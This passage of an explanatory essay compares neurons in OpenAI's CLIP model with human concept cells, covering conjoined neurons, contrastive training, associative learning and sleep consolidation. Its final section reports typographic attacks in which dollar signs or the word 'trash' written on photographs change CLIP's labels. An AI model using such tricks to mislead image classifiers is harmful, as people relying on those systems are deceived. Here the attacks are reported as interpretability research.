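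Other CLIP neurons, which Goh and colleagues call "conjoined", respond to unrelated subjects. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and the word "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The subjects are superficially similar in one form, usually spelling, but the neuron also responds to them in forms where they have nothing in common. For instance, an angel neuron that responds to "Los Angeles" also responds to California on a world map.

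Words with similar spellings look alike to a network that processes words as pixels. Conjoined neurons may therefore be CLIP's version of responses to shared looks, except that the names look alike rather than the faces. Goh and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, the network may have been unable to distinguish the words early in training, and the neuron may have kept both meanings after the network learned the difference. Second, the network may still distinguish the subjects poorly in some cases, such as when words appear in very large letters. Third, storing two subjects in one neuron may be more efficient.

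The researchers have not ruled out coincidence. CLIP has thousands of neurons, many of which respond to several things, and two words can resemble each other in many ways. Someone who looks through enough combinations will find a few with similar spelling. A fair test would count how often the things a neuron responds to have similar names, then compare that with the rate for randomly chosen pairs.

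The closest human example is the unit that fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had confused the two buildings, which fits the idea that a neuron responds to both of two things when the person cannot tell them apart. Researchers could look for a human counterpart to the Philadelphia neuron by showing patients names that are spelled alike but belong to unrelated people.

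### Public captions and private acquaintance

The web score that De Falco and colleagues used is close to what CLIP learns. In theory, contrastive training pushes the matching score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, towards

log [ P(image, caption) / (P(image) × P(caption)) ]

This compares how often an image and a caption occur together with how often they would by chance. It has the same form as the web score, with an image and a caption in place of two names. CLIP's associations therefore come from what many people have published together, which helps explain why its neurons resemble topic features.

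The neurons' associations also depend on who published the training data and when. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues think that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well as the one for Trump. They found that a combination of neurons for Russia responds strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that American white nationalists had adopted. They doubt that Russians would consider Pepe a symbol of their country, and describe the association as Russia "as understood by the US".

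A patient also knows things that nobody has published. The hippocampal neuron responded to two celebrities and a patient's relative, a link that no set of captions would contain. Another neuron, in the parahippocampal cortex, fired for two of the researchers working with the patient but not for a third. Those two appear together on the web as co-authors, but the patient knew them from the hospital ward.

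De Falco and colleagues report that the single units fitted the patients' own ratings better than the web scores, as one would expect if personal experience determines the responses. But the evidence is limited. They compared 19 units with 129, and the ratings covered a small set of pictures that the researchers had selected partly because they drew responses. Only the ratings included relatives, so the two scores also covered different people.

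Many of a patient's associations are nevertheless public. People learn from films and newspapers that two actors worked together, and without such shared knowledge the web score would not have predicted the responses of 261 units. But CLIP could learn only from what people had put online, while a patient who has watched one film or met one researcher can connect things that hardly anyone else would.

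### Graded and all-or-none responses

In the Trump neuron, an activation of 15 standard deviations means something different from one of 35, and the matching score can use the difference because it multiplies each channel by a weight. Most concept cells fire in a nearly all-or-none way, so the strength of a response does not show which of two people the patient knows better or which is more closely associated with a third.

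The brain could still represent degrees of association by the number of cells that respond to both subjects. If a picture activates 5.4 million cells, as estimates of sparseness suggest, a strongly associated subject, with a response probability of 4%, would activate about 216,000 of the same cells. A weakly associated subject, with a probability of 1%, would activate 54,000. The overlap can therefore take almost any value, even though each cell either responds or does not. A researcher cannot see these degrees of association by recording one cell, whereas a single CLIP neuron shows much of the pattern.

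Cao and colleagues found a related difference between people and monkeys. In the visual cortex of macaques, many face cells respond along an axis, meaning that their firing increases steadily as a face changes in one direction, such as becoming rounder. In the human amygdala and hippocampus, only a few neurons did this, no more than expected by chance. Neurons there responded to faces within an area of the map, so a face that was too extreme in any direction could fall outside it. A CLIP neuron adds up weighted inputs from earlier layers and sets negative results to zero. This makes it more like the monkey cells, because more of the right input increases its value unless something else counteracts it.

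What a graded neuron seems to track can depend on which responses one counts. Goh and colleagues sorted more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, came mainly from images of people of African descent. The researchers suggest that almost any picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, while flags are rare but strong evidence.

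The dispute about human cells may have a similar origin. De Falco and colleagues counted only responses of more than five standard deviations above baseline and found that these tracked associations. Cao and colleagues accepted much weaker responses and found that these tracked shared looks. A cell might fire strongly for a few associated people and slightly more than usual for strangers who resemble one of them, in which case each team would be right about the responses it counted. A slight increase is hard to detect in a single presentation, so testing this would require showing each face many times, perhaps 30, as in the Buenos Aires experiments.

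## How the selectivity is acquired

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions and then fixed its weights, so its neurons still respond as they did when training ended. Human cells can change while researchers record from them. In one experiment lasting about half an hour, cells that had responded to a picture of a person began to respond to a place after the patient learned to imagine that person there.

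### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts CLIP's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model matches pictures with captions. The training program takes a batch of N pairs. The image side turns picture i into a list of numbers u_i, and the text side turns caption j into a list v_j of the same length. CLIP scales both lists to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives a similarity between −1 and 1:

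s_ij = u_i · v_j

The program converts each picture's similarities with all N captions into probabilities, and does the same for each caption and all N pictures. The loss is high if the correct partners get low probabilities:

L_pictures = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

L_captions = −(1/N) Σ_j log [ exp(s_jj/τ) / Σ_i exp(s_ij/τ) ]

L = (L_pictures + L_captions) / 2

The logarithm is the natural one. The temperature τ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities, and CLIP learns it along with the weights.

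Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities and τ = 0.1:

| Picture | "Spider-Man at the premiere" | "Striker celebrates his goal" | "Spider in the bath" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor in a Spider-Man suit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Footballer in red and blue | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| House spider | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

This model detects red and blue clothing but does not recognize the hero. For the first picture, dividing the similarities by τ gives 2, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 2.72. The correct caption therefore gets a probability of 7.39/17.50, or 42%, which adds 0.86 to the sum. The correct captions for the other two pictures each get a probability of 84% and add 0.17, so L_pictures is 0.40. Down the columns, the correct pictures get probabilities of 58%, 71% and 84%, and L_captions is 0.36. The total loss is 0.38. A model that assigned equal probabilities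 would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

Now suppose a channel for Spider-Man develops and raises the first similarity in the table from 0.20 to 0.40, with no other change. The probability of matching the first picture to its own caption rises to 84%, and the loss halves to 0.19.

The size of each adjustment depends on the error in the model's probabilities. The loss term for picture i changes with the similarity s_ij at the rate (p_ij − y_ij)/τ, where p_ij is the probability the model gives caption j and y_ij is 1 for the correct caption and 0 for the others. In the table, training pushes the first picture away from the football caption with a strength of 0.42 and from the bath caption with a strength of 0.16 (both before division by τ). OpenAI's batches contained tens of thousands of pairs, so a picture of Spider-Man would often have been compared with captions about other costumed heroes,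 and the colours of the suit would not have been enough to identify the correct caption.

### Why captions favour a feature that joins a face, a costume and a name

The word "Spider-Man" can appear in the caption of a photograph of the suit, a film still of Peter Parker's face, or a picture of a comic with the hero's name on the cover. These pictures look very different, but CLIP is trained to give each one a high similarity score with much the same text. A channel that is active for all three makes this easier, because the text encoder then only has to give weight to that channel.

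Goh and colleagues explain such features by the alignment of CLIP's text and image sides during training. They expect any language model to develop features for topics, so either CLIP's text side would have to lose these features or its image side would have to develop visual counterparts. They call the result "inverse grounding" because researchers often hope that pictures will give language models a better understanding of the world, whereas here language gave an image model more abstract features. Writing good captions also requires cultural knowledge, such as recognizing the sport in a stadium photograph and sometimes the players.

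This explains why CLIP represents Spider-Man, but not why it does so in a single neuron. Three channels, one each for the suit, the face and the name, would work as well if the caption gave weight to all three. The matching score alone gives no reason to use one neuron rather than a combination. In the approximate formula xᵀWt/(‖x‖‖t‖), suppose we replace the channel values x with Rx and the weights W with RW, where R is any rotation. Every score stays the same, but Spider-Man could now be spread over hundreds of channels.

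Something else in the network must therefore favour single channels. A plausible candidate is the step that sets negative values to zero, since it treats each channel separately and a rotation would disrupt it. Goh and colleagues report that single neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, but only as their qualitative experience, without measurements.

The contrastive loss may not be essential either. In earlier experiments, CLIP's developers had trained a version to generate captions word by word, and they shared it with Goh and colleagues, who found its features "pretty similar". One can see why from what such a model learns:

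log P(caption | image) = log [ P(image, caption) / (P(image) × P(caption)) ] + log P(caption)

The first term on the right is the quantity that contrastive training approximates, and the second does not depend on the image, so both kinds of training require the image side to extract the same information. Testing whether captions are essential would require training a network of the same design on the same images without captions. Goh and colleagues report no such control, and they acknowledge that earlier image models may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons.

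### Which people get a neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. Which other people get one is partly chance. The researchers think a person is more likely to get a neuron if they appear often in the training data and others react to them strongly. The known examples fit this. One neuron responds to paintings of Jesus Christ, his written name, crosses and crowns of thorns. Another responds to Hitler's face, Nazi symbols, historical documents and German food. But the researchers did not count how often each person appears in the data or measure how strongly people react to them.

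"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" surveyed four CLIP models and found a Trump neuron in each. If the chance of a Trump neuron in any one model were 50%, all four would have one about 6% of the time. This is weaker evidence for a higher chance than it would be if the researchers had chosen Trump in advance. Among twenty equally prominent people with a 50% chance each, about one would be expected to have a neuron in all four models by luck. The four models also learned from the same data, so the result is little guide to what models trained on different images would learn.

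CLIP's neurons for regions of the world show that frequency is not the only factor. Every model has a neuron for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom, which surely appears in more English captions. In those models, a neuron for Europe seems to cover it. Goh and colleagues suggest that models differ more in whether they have a neuron for a subject when it belongs to a natural larger group, as the United Kingdom does but Australia, a continent as well as a country, does not. The same may be true of people. Hillary Clinton has no neuron of her own, but she weakly activates several whose main subject is something else.

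### A relative at the Eiffel Tower

The best evidence of learning in human cells comes from Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*. They tested 14 patients in 25 sessions. After a screening session with about 105 pictures, they made three to eight pairs, each with a person or animal and a landmark, where some cell responded to one picture but not the other. They then pasted a cutout of the person or animal in front of the landmark, to look like a photograph taken there.

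The patients first looked at each single picture six times. They then went through about 15 rounds in which they saw the combined and single pictures and had to choose the right landmark for each face. Afterwards, they named the person paired with each landmark, and in 22 of the sessions they looked at all the single pictures again. Because the first and last tasks were identical, comparing them shows whether the responses had changed for reasons other than the task.

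One hippocampal neuron initially fired about 13 times per second for a member of the patient's family and 3.6 times per second for the Eiffel Tower, no more than its resting rate. The patient learned the pair after seeing a picture combining them once. Afterward, the neuron averaged 7.6 spikes per second for the tower alone. Its response to the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8, so it had not simply become more active. In another patient, a multi-unit in the parahippocampal cortex responded to the White House. After the patient learned to associate the building with the volleyball player Kerri Walsh, the multi-unit's response to her rose from 5 to almost 14 spikes per second.

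Ison and colleagues recorded 613 units, of which 51 responded to a person or landmark before learning. Of those 51, 21 (41%) began to respond to the picture paired with that person or landmark, whereas two or three would be expected by chance. Fourteen of the 21 had first responded to a person and seven to a landmark. Their average response to the paired picture almost tripled, and their firing increased more for that picture than for the others.

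Patients learned 98% of the pairs and needed 2.9 rounds on average, with a median of two. To compare the patients' answers with the firing of their cells, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each:

f(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(−β(x − α)))

Here x is the round, α is the round at which the curve is halfway up, β is the curve's steepness, and γ and λ set its lower and upper ends. When the researchers aligned each cell's responses to the round in which the patient had learned the pair, the steepness of the cells' curve rose from 1.6 to 3.1. The firing therefore changed at about the time of learning. The researchers also conclude that it changed abruptly, but this is harder to establish, since a rapid but gradual change over two rounds would look much like a jump.

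Timing can again help show whether a cell responds to the Eiffel Tower itself or only because the tower reminds the patient of the relative, since being reminded would delay the response. The response to the partner started later in eight of the 21 units, and the other 13 showed no significant difference in timing. Each explanation may therefore be right for some of the cells, though the test could have missed short delays among the 13.

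The new association seems to have widened the responses of existing cells without recruiting new ones. Of the 562 units that had not responded to anything before learning, only three changed their response to a pair more than to the other pictures. If each of seven pairs had recruited its own group of cells, with the average sparseness of 0.54% that Waydo and colleagues estimated for the MTL, about 20 units should have changed in this way. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different criteria for a response.

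The cells became less selective when they began responding to the partner as well. Before learning, a classifier using the firing of one of the 21 units correctly identified which picture of the pair the patient was looking at in 72% of cases. After learning, it was correct in 56% of cases, not much better than guessing.

The 41% figure is surprisingly high. For long-standing associations, De Falco and colleagues found that a cell responding to one subject responds to a strongly associated one only about 4% of the time. Part of the gap may come from De Falco and colleagues' stricter criterion of five standard deviations, since Ison and colleagues accepted any response significantly different from baseline at the 5% level. Ison and colleagues' patients had also just seen the same few pairs repeatedly. But if the gap is real, most of the new responses must disappear. Ison and colleagues expect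 some of them to fade for this reason, but they could not follow the cells long enough to find out.

The experiment also used the same picture of each landmark throughout, so it does not show whether the neuron would have responded to a different photograph of the Eiffel Tower or to its written name. A neuron that had linked two concepts, and not just two images, should respond to either.

Cells in the MTL can also learn to anticipate a picture. *Learning of anticipatory responses in single neurons* reports that, as patients learned arbitrary sequences of pictures, neurons began to fire before their preferred picture appeared. Each neuron's preferred picture stays the same, and the patient learns when to expect it.

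### Familiar people and first presentations

MTL cells are most likely to respond to pictures of the patients themselves, their families and the researchers who work with them, followed by celebrities and then strangers. Rey and colleagues, who summarize this finding in their 2014 review, infer that more neurons respond to a person who matters more to the patient. But the same ranking could arise if each person activated the same number of neurons and familiar people drew stronger responses, since stronger responses would pass the threshold more often.

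The researchers rank near the top although the patients had met them only in hospital. This fits with *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, which concludes that such responses can form "within less than a day or two". Patients will have seen many celebrities far more often, so the total number of encounters cannot explain the ranking.

Rey and colleagues suggest that current events also influence selectivity. One unit responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, although the patient later reported no particular interest in the royal family. Another responded to the cricketer Alastair Cook two months after he starred in a series against Australia. These examples are weak evidence because nobody recorded from the same cells a year earlier or later.

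Repetition during an experiment does not create the responses. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that cells respond to their preferred subject the first time it appears. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, units responded to pictures and written names before the patients had seen the picture story they were going to learn. Showing a picture repeatedly weakens the response. When Rey and colleagues presented pictures 25 to 35 times, the responses declined until about the fifteenth presentation and then stayed steady above the resting rate. A CLIP neuron, by contrast, has the same activation each time it receives the same picture.

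### How concept cells might form

The visual cortex probably produces much of the invariance seen in concept cells before signals reach the MTL. In monkeys, the anterior medial patch, one of the areas specialized for faces, contains cells that respond to particular individuals from any angle. If people have similar cells, a concept cell for Halle Berry would only need to connect a few partly invariant inputs, such as one for her face and one for her written name, rather than learn what her different photographs have in common.

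Reddy and Thorpe (2014), in *Concept Cells through Associative Learning of High-Level Representations*, propose, as their title indicates, that concept cells arise through associative learning. The Eiffel Tower experiment supports the idea that cells can learn associations, but the association was between two concepts. The proposal requires the same mechanism to link different forms of one concept, such as a face and a name. One can argue that this is a small step, because the link between a face and a name is as arbitrary as the link between a face and a landmark.

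A commentary on Barwich's article disputes her claim that associative learning distinguishes concept cells from grandmother cells, because a multimodal grandmother cell would also need such learning. The objection is sound as far as the definitions go, since neither term specifies how a cell acquires its selectivity.

Association explains how a cell comes to respond to more things, but not why it stays silent for nearly everything else. Rey and colleagues suggest that this silence results from competition between cells. Interneurons in the MTL respond to many pictures and could suppress all but the most strongly activated cells. Their review also describes a detailed computer model of the visual system by Waydo and Koch, who required its representation to be sparse. The model learned from unlabelled images to tell people and objects apart in different views.

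A mathematical model in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells* (2019) combines both steps. It has two layers, loosely based on the hippocampus, in which many cells receive the same input. Each cell in the first layer learns to respond to a single stimulus. The second layer then receives the first layer's responses to K stimuli in succession:

s(t) = Σ_i y_i χ_i(t)

Here y_i is the first layer's response to stimulus i, and χ_i(t) switches from 0 to 1 when that stimulus appears and stays at 1 until the end of the sequence. The responses therefore overlap in time, and a cell in the second layer can come to respond to the whole set of stimuli, which represents a concept in the model. Different stimuli activate different cells in the first layer, so the responses do not interfere.

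In the model from *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, each cell learns only from its own input and output, whereas CLIP is trained with a loss computed for the whole network. Sparse responses also emerge in the model without being built in, if each cell has many inputs. The model shows that simple rules could produce concept cells, but not that the brain follows them. The cells in its first layer are also more selective than most MTL cells seem to be, which are estimated to respond to dozens of subjects each.

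### Speed, data and supervision

CLIP trained on 400 million captioned pictures, which would take a person 19 years to view at one per second for 16 hours a day. The patients needed about two rounds to learn a pair, such as a relative and the Eiffel Tower. But these figures describe different stages of learning. CLIP started with random weights and had to learn about edges, faces and spelling from its training data. The patients had spent decades seeing and reading, and they already knew both members of the pair. Researchers had also chosen the pairs because a cell already responded to one of the two.

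It would be fairer to compare the patients with a CLIP model that has finished training. Anyone with the weights could train it further on pictures of a new person, but this would change weights that CLIP also uses for other subjects. A program could instead recognize the person from a single photograph by storing the image encoder's output and comparing it with the outputs for later photographs. However, this would leave the neurons unchanged, and the memory of the person would be outside the network.

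Theories of memory commonly make a similar division, in which the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly. Ison and colleagues note that, according to modelling studies, the distributed representations outside the hippocampus do not support fast learning. In speed, CLIP's training is closer to learning in the cortex. But learning in the hippocampus is not always as fast as it was in the patients. Monkeys learning to connect scenes with eye movements for a reward needed 14 to 17 trials in two thirds of cases.

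The two also differ in supervision. CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, and its errors are used to adjust the weights in all its layers. As far as anyone knows, no comparable signal reaches cells in the hippocampus, and models of how concept cells form work without one. But the difference is smaller than it might appear, because people also learn names from others, often while looking at the person being named, which is much like seeing a picture with a caption.

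How strongly people react to someone seems to matter in both cases, but for CLIP those people are millions of strangers. A few dozen photographs of a hospital researcher would have had practically no effect among the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on. In a patient, a few days of contact with that researcher can be enough to make neurons more likely to respond to the researcher than to film stars.

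Processing images does not change CLIP's weights, so the original models cannot have a neuron for anyone who became famous after OpenAI collected the training data in 2019. A patient's cells can change during an experiment, so a list of the subjects a cell responds to describes the cell only on the days when researchers recorded it.

### What nobody has watched

Researchers have seen cells that responded to one subject start responding to a second. They have also found cells that responded to people the patient had met a day or two earlier, but they have not recorded such a cell both before and after the meeting. Before the meeting, the cell may have been silent, or it may have responded to someone else, perhaps a person who reminded the patient of the new acquaintance. An experimenter could test this by showing patients a photograph of a colleague before the colleague first visits the ward,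 but would have to track the same cell for a day or more.

Nobody has recorded a concept cell acquiring its first concept and developing it over years. In the experiment by Ison and colleagues, the electrodes stayed in place for seven to ten days, and the recordings varied too much from day to day to follow changes over longer periods. The idea that a cell first links a face to a name and then gradually adds relatives, colleagues and places is an inference from short experiments and from cells whose history is unknown.

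Goh and colleagues likewise studied finished models, so we don't know whether neuron 244 responded first to spiders, to the Spider-Man suit or to the printed word "spider". For CLIP, researchers could find out by training a new model, saving copies at regular intervals and testing the same neuron in each.

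## What the responses are used for and how they unfold in time

A person has usually recognized a picture by the time a concept cell fires. According to *Perceptual and contextual awareness* (Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga, 2014), recognition occurs between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, and the firing starts at about 300 milliseconds, or 50 to 100 milliseconds earlier in the parahippocampal cortex.

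Part of the evidence comes from an experiment with barely visible faces. Each face appeared for 57 milliseconds, followed by a masking image, and the researchers adjusted the visual noise until participants saw about half of the faces. About 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, an electrical wave over the back of the head predicted whether the participant would report seeing it.

The firing of concept cells also depends on recognition. In another masking experiment, the cells fired when the patient recognized a picture, but not when the patient failed to recognize the same picture shown for the same duration. When researchers showed a different picture to each eye, the firing followed the one the patient perceived. The timing of the firing and the effects of brain damage make it unlikely that the cells cause recognition, although both experiments would be consistent with that.

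Before anyone knew how important the MTL was for memory, surgeons removed MTL tissue from both sides of the brain of an epilepsy patient known as H.M. He could no longer form new memories, and he lost some recent ones. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he still performed much like healthy people on tests of perception and general knowledge, apart from subtle deficits that researchers later attributed to damage outside the MTL. He knew he had once had a birthday party, years before the operation, but not where it was or who came. Other patients with similar MTL damage can still recognize faces they learned before it, but they have trouble imagining new scenes.

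Navajas and colleagues therefore distinguish perceptual awareness, which is recognizing what one sees, from contextual awareness, which is having the related memories and associations come to mind. They link concept cells to contextual awareness. The patients can recognize things without these cells, but the cells may still contribute to recognition in a healthy brain.

### Firing without the preferred picture

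Concept cells also fire when patients think of someone they cannot see. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients retold short stories from memory. Of 22 units that had responded to a person or place while the patients were learning the stories, 16 also fired differently for the two subjects during recall. A classifier using all the recorded units could predict which subject a patient would name, starting about 2.5 seconds before the patient said it.

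*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a similar result for a longer story. Patients had to name the next item before a picture confirmed the answer. In the five seconds before the picture, concept cells fired more if the answer was their preferred subject, by an average of 1.5 standard deviations in the hippocampus and 0.75 in the amygdala. Cells in the parahippocampal cortex showed no significant increase. Patients said the name during those five seconds, so the cells may partly have been responding to its sound, but this cannot explain firing that starts seconds before the name.

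Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, varied what patients had to think about while showing them the same pictures. They recorded 2,512 units in 12 patients. In each trial, the patient read a question such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?", saw two pictures one after the other, and indicated which was the answer. The pictures came from a set of four that the researchers had chosen because cells responded to them. One cell fired for a tie, and whether it also fired for other pictures depended on the task:

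| Task | Pictures shown | Response to pictures other than the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two pictures | tie, then strawberry | yes, after a delay |
| Count the red crosses between pictures | tie, then strawberry | no |
| Compare each picture with a third thing named in the question | tie, then strawberry | no |
| Compare each picture with a tie, named in the question | pretzel, then strawberry | yes, to both, after a delay |

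In the third task, the patient had just seen the tie but was comparing the strawberry with something else. The response therefore required a comparison with the tie.

Bausch and colleagues classed 61 units as concept neurons, partly because they responded to questions that named their preferred subject. Of these, 33 also responded to other pictures when the patient had to compare them with the preferred subject. These responses began about 400 milliseconds later than responses to the preferred picture, which leaves time for the patient to recognize the new picture and then think back to the preferred one.

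The kind of comparison also mattered. When the question was "Brighter?", which can be answered without thinking about what the pictures show, the average response to the second picture was not significantly different from zero.

Cells could stop firing completely after the first picture and fire again during the second. Bausch and colleagues suggest that the brain stored the tie without continuous firing, perhaps through temporary changes in the connections between cells. But silence in one recorded cell is weak evidence for this, because many other cells presumably respond to ties, and some may have kept firing.

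The researchers also found 22 pairs of concept neurons on the same bundle of wires. In one pair, one cell preferred a pretzel and the other a strawberry. When the patient had to compare the two and saw the pretzel first, both cells fired while the strawberry was on the screen. Across the pairs, the cell for the second picture tended to fire about 300 milliseconds before the cell for the first. This order remained after the researchers subtracted the correlations between one cell's firing in one trial and the other's in the next, so the timing of the pictures alone does not explain it. Bausch and colleagues think that such sequences could strengthen the connection between two cells and so store the relation.

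Pronouns can also activate the cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a 2024 study in which hippocampal neurons that responded to a particular person became active again when the patient encountered a pronoun referring to that person. Unlike a name, "she" can refer to any woman, so the word alone does not determine the response, and the patient has to work out who it refers to.

### The same person in two stories

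If concept cells help store events, their firing might differ between two events that involve the same person. In rodents and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* tested for this context dependence in 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients.

For each session, the researchers chose two people or places that neurons had responded to and wrote two stories about each. Each story had a time, a place, a person and an action. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, happens to meet Jackie Chan and receives a compliment on his shirt. The patients learned and retold the stories over 10 to 15 rounds.

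While the patients were learning, 33 units responded more to one of the two subjects. Only one of these 33 also responded differently to the two stories about its subject, and none of the 22 units recorded during recall did. A classifier using all recorded units identified the subject in 84% of cases during learning, compared with 50% expected from guessing, but it identified the story in only 46%.

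Because finding no difference does not prove that the responses were the same, the researchers also used an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. At least 95% of the cases without a significant difference passed. Showing the same picture of the person in both stories could have made the responses more alike during learning, but not during recall, when the patients saw no picture of the person.

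These results bear on a dispute about how the hippocampus stores single events. Other researchers have reported cells that seem to code whole episodes. In one experiment, people imagined unique episodes and later recalled them, and a significant number of neurons were active both times for the same episode. On this view, a cell codes a combination, such as one person in one place on one occasion. Coding combinations would help keep similar memories apart.

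Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experiment compared only one instance of imagining an episode with one of recalling it, so the match may not be reliable. They also argue that a cell for a person who appeared in only one episode would have behaved the same way. To tell the two kinds of cell apart, researchers need two episodes with the same person, which the study with the stories provided. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* also mentions an experiment that reported different responses to pictures of one person depending on whether the picture was a target, but notes that nobody compared those responses statistically.

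The second objection seems decisive against that experiment, but the study of the stories does not rule out episode cells. Its researchers had chosen people and places for which they had already found cells, and they could not do the same for stories they had just invented. Waydo and colleagues estimated that a picture activates 0.54% of cells. If a story activated the same share, we would expect about 16 responses to single stories among 737 units and four stories. If it activated 0.1%, the estimate for the nearly silent majority of hippocampal cells, we would expect only about three.

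The test may also have been too strict to detect weak effects. At the 1% level, about seven of the 704 units that responded to neither subject should have appeared by chance to distinguish between stories, but none did. The data therefore count against episode cells that are as common as concept cells, but they can't exclude much rarer ones.

The tie cell shows why the two kinds of coding are hard to tell apart. It fired at a strawberry in some trials but not others, so it might seem to code a combination of tie, strawberry and task. But in the trials where it fired, the patient had reason to think of a tie, so one can also describe it as a cell that codes ties and can be activated by different things.

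*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* proposes that if the cells for a person and a place fire the same way in every story, the memory of a particular story has to depend on which groups of cells become active together. It suggests that this could also explain why brain scans show effects of context in the human hippocampus. A scan measures the combined activity of many cells, which would change with the place even if the cells for the person responded as before.

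### A story during sleep

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* examined whether the cells that respond to a story's pictures fire together after a patient learns the story. In the evening, 17 patients learned a picture story of 6 to 12 slides, built from pictures that had drawn responses. They recalled it six times, slept while the electrodes continued recording, and recalled it again in the morning. The researchers tracked 1,415 units through the night, 86 of them concept cells.

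The researchers measured joint activity by correlating two cells' spike counts across 250-millisecond periods. During slow-wave sleep, the deep stage that many theories associate with storing facts and events, the average correlation was 0.039 for pairs of hippocampal concept cells and 0.018 for pairs of unresponsive cells with similar firing rates. During ripples, short bursts of fast waves in the hippocampus, it rose to 0.182 for the concept cells and 0.040 for the others. In rodents, the hippocampus is thought to consolidate memories of places during ripples.

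The difference is clear, but it is based on 14 pairs of concept cells, or 13 during ripples. The study also compared these concept cells with unresponsive cells, not with concept cells for subjects outside the story. Concept cells may be more correlated with one another than other cells are, regardless of what the patient has learned.

The researchers addressed this with a larger group of hippocampal cells that responded to one picture but not necessarily to its name. Pairs of these cells whose firing was more correlated during recall also tended to be more correlated during learning (a correlation of 0.464 across pairs), in the first hour afterwards (0.385) and in slow-wave sleep (0.202). The correlation between recall and the period before the experiment was slightly higher than the one for sleep, at 0.220, but it was not significant because it covered only 53 pairs, compared with about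 110 for sleep. Some of the pairs that fired together in sleep may therefore have done so before the patient knew the story. The correlations for learning and the first hour afterwards are better evidence that learning the story linked the cells.

The sleeping brain did not seem to repeat the story in order. Many pairs of cells had a preferred firing order, with typical delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds in the hippocampus, short enough to change the connection between them. But in slow-wave sleep, the order matched the story for 11 of 28 hippocampal pairs, when 14 would be expected by chance. With so few pairs, the true share could be from about 24% to 58%, which rules out a strong tendency to replay the story forwards.

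In rodents, by contrast, cells that fire one after another along a path tend to fire in the same order during rest. The researchers suggest that a rodent's place cells already have a preferred order, and that the hippocampus assigns them to successive places on a new path. A patient's concept cells respond to particular concepts before the story begins, so the hippocampus cannot assign them to the story's characters in order of appearance.

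It is also unknown whether the joint firing helped the patients remember. They recalled 94% of the items the next morning, so there were few forgotten items to compare with the remembered ones.

### From CLIP's neurons to an answer

CLIP processes a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Each picture takes the same number of steps, and the result does not depend on any earlier picture. After the last convolutional layer, CLIP pools the positions in the picture and compares the result with the caption. Written out by channel, the approximate matching score from the first section multiplies each channel's value x_k by a weight that depends on the caption t:

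score = Σ_k x_k (W t)_k / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

Goh and colleagues used these weights to see how CLIP represents emotions for which it has no dedicated neuron. The caption "I feel jealous" gives weight to neurons for success and grumpiness, and "I feel bored" to neurons for relaxation and grumpiness. Because the formula ignores where things are in the picture, the researchers checked it by giving CLIP a blank image and artificially raising the activation of the most important neuron for an emotion. The score for the emotion word increased, which shows directly that such a neuron affects the output.

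A few of CLIP's neurons can be enough to identify an object. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe, a classifier that adds up weighted neuron activations, with most weights set to zero during training. It sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, using three neurons per category on average. The correct category was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Many neurons contributed to several categories, such as one for string instruments that contributed to guitars, violins, cellos and banjos. The probe shows how much information a few neurons contain, but CLIP itself uses all of its channels to match a picture with a caption.

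### Written words that change the answer

The neurons' responses to printed words also helped researchers predict CLIP's mistakes. One neuron, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so writing dollar signs across a photograph should make the model more likely to label it a piggy bank. When Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a linear probe, the label changed to "piggy bank" for 36.4% of them. Writing the word "trash" changed the label to "waste container" for 95.4%, although the letters altered only 7.6% of the pixels.

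In both cases, the researchers found the text by looking at what the neurons responded to, and the text was not the name of the category, so the effect involved more than matching letters with a label. But dollar signs in a picture change many neurons at once. To show that the finance neuron causes the error, researchers would have to add the signs while holding that neuron at its earlier value and see whether the error disappears. Goh and colleagues do not report such a test.

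"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also compares CLIP with people on the Stroop test, in which a word such as "green" appears in another colour and the participant has to name the colour. People are slower and make more mistakes when the word and colour conflict. CLIP cannot take longer over a harder picture, so the comparison relies on errors, and CLIP made many. A weakness of the comparison is that people are told to ignore the word, whereas CLIP only chooses between captions, and a caption about green can fit the word "green" as well as the colour.

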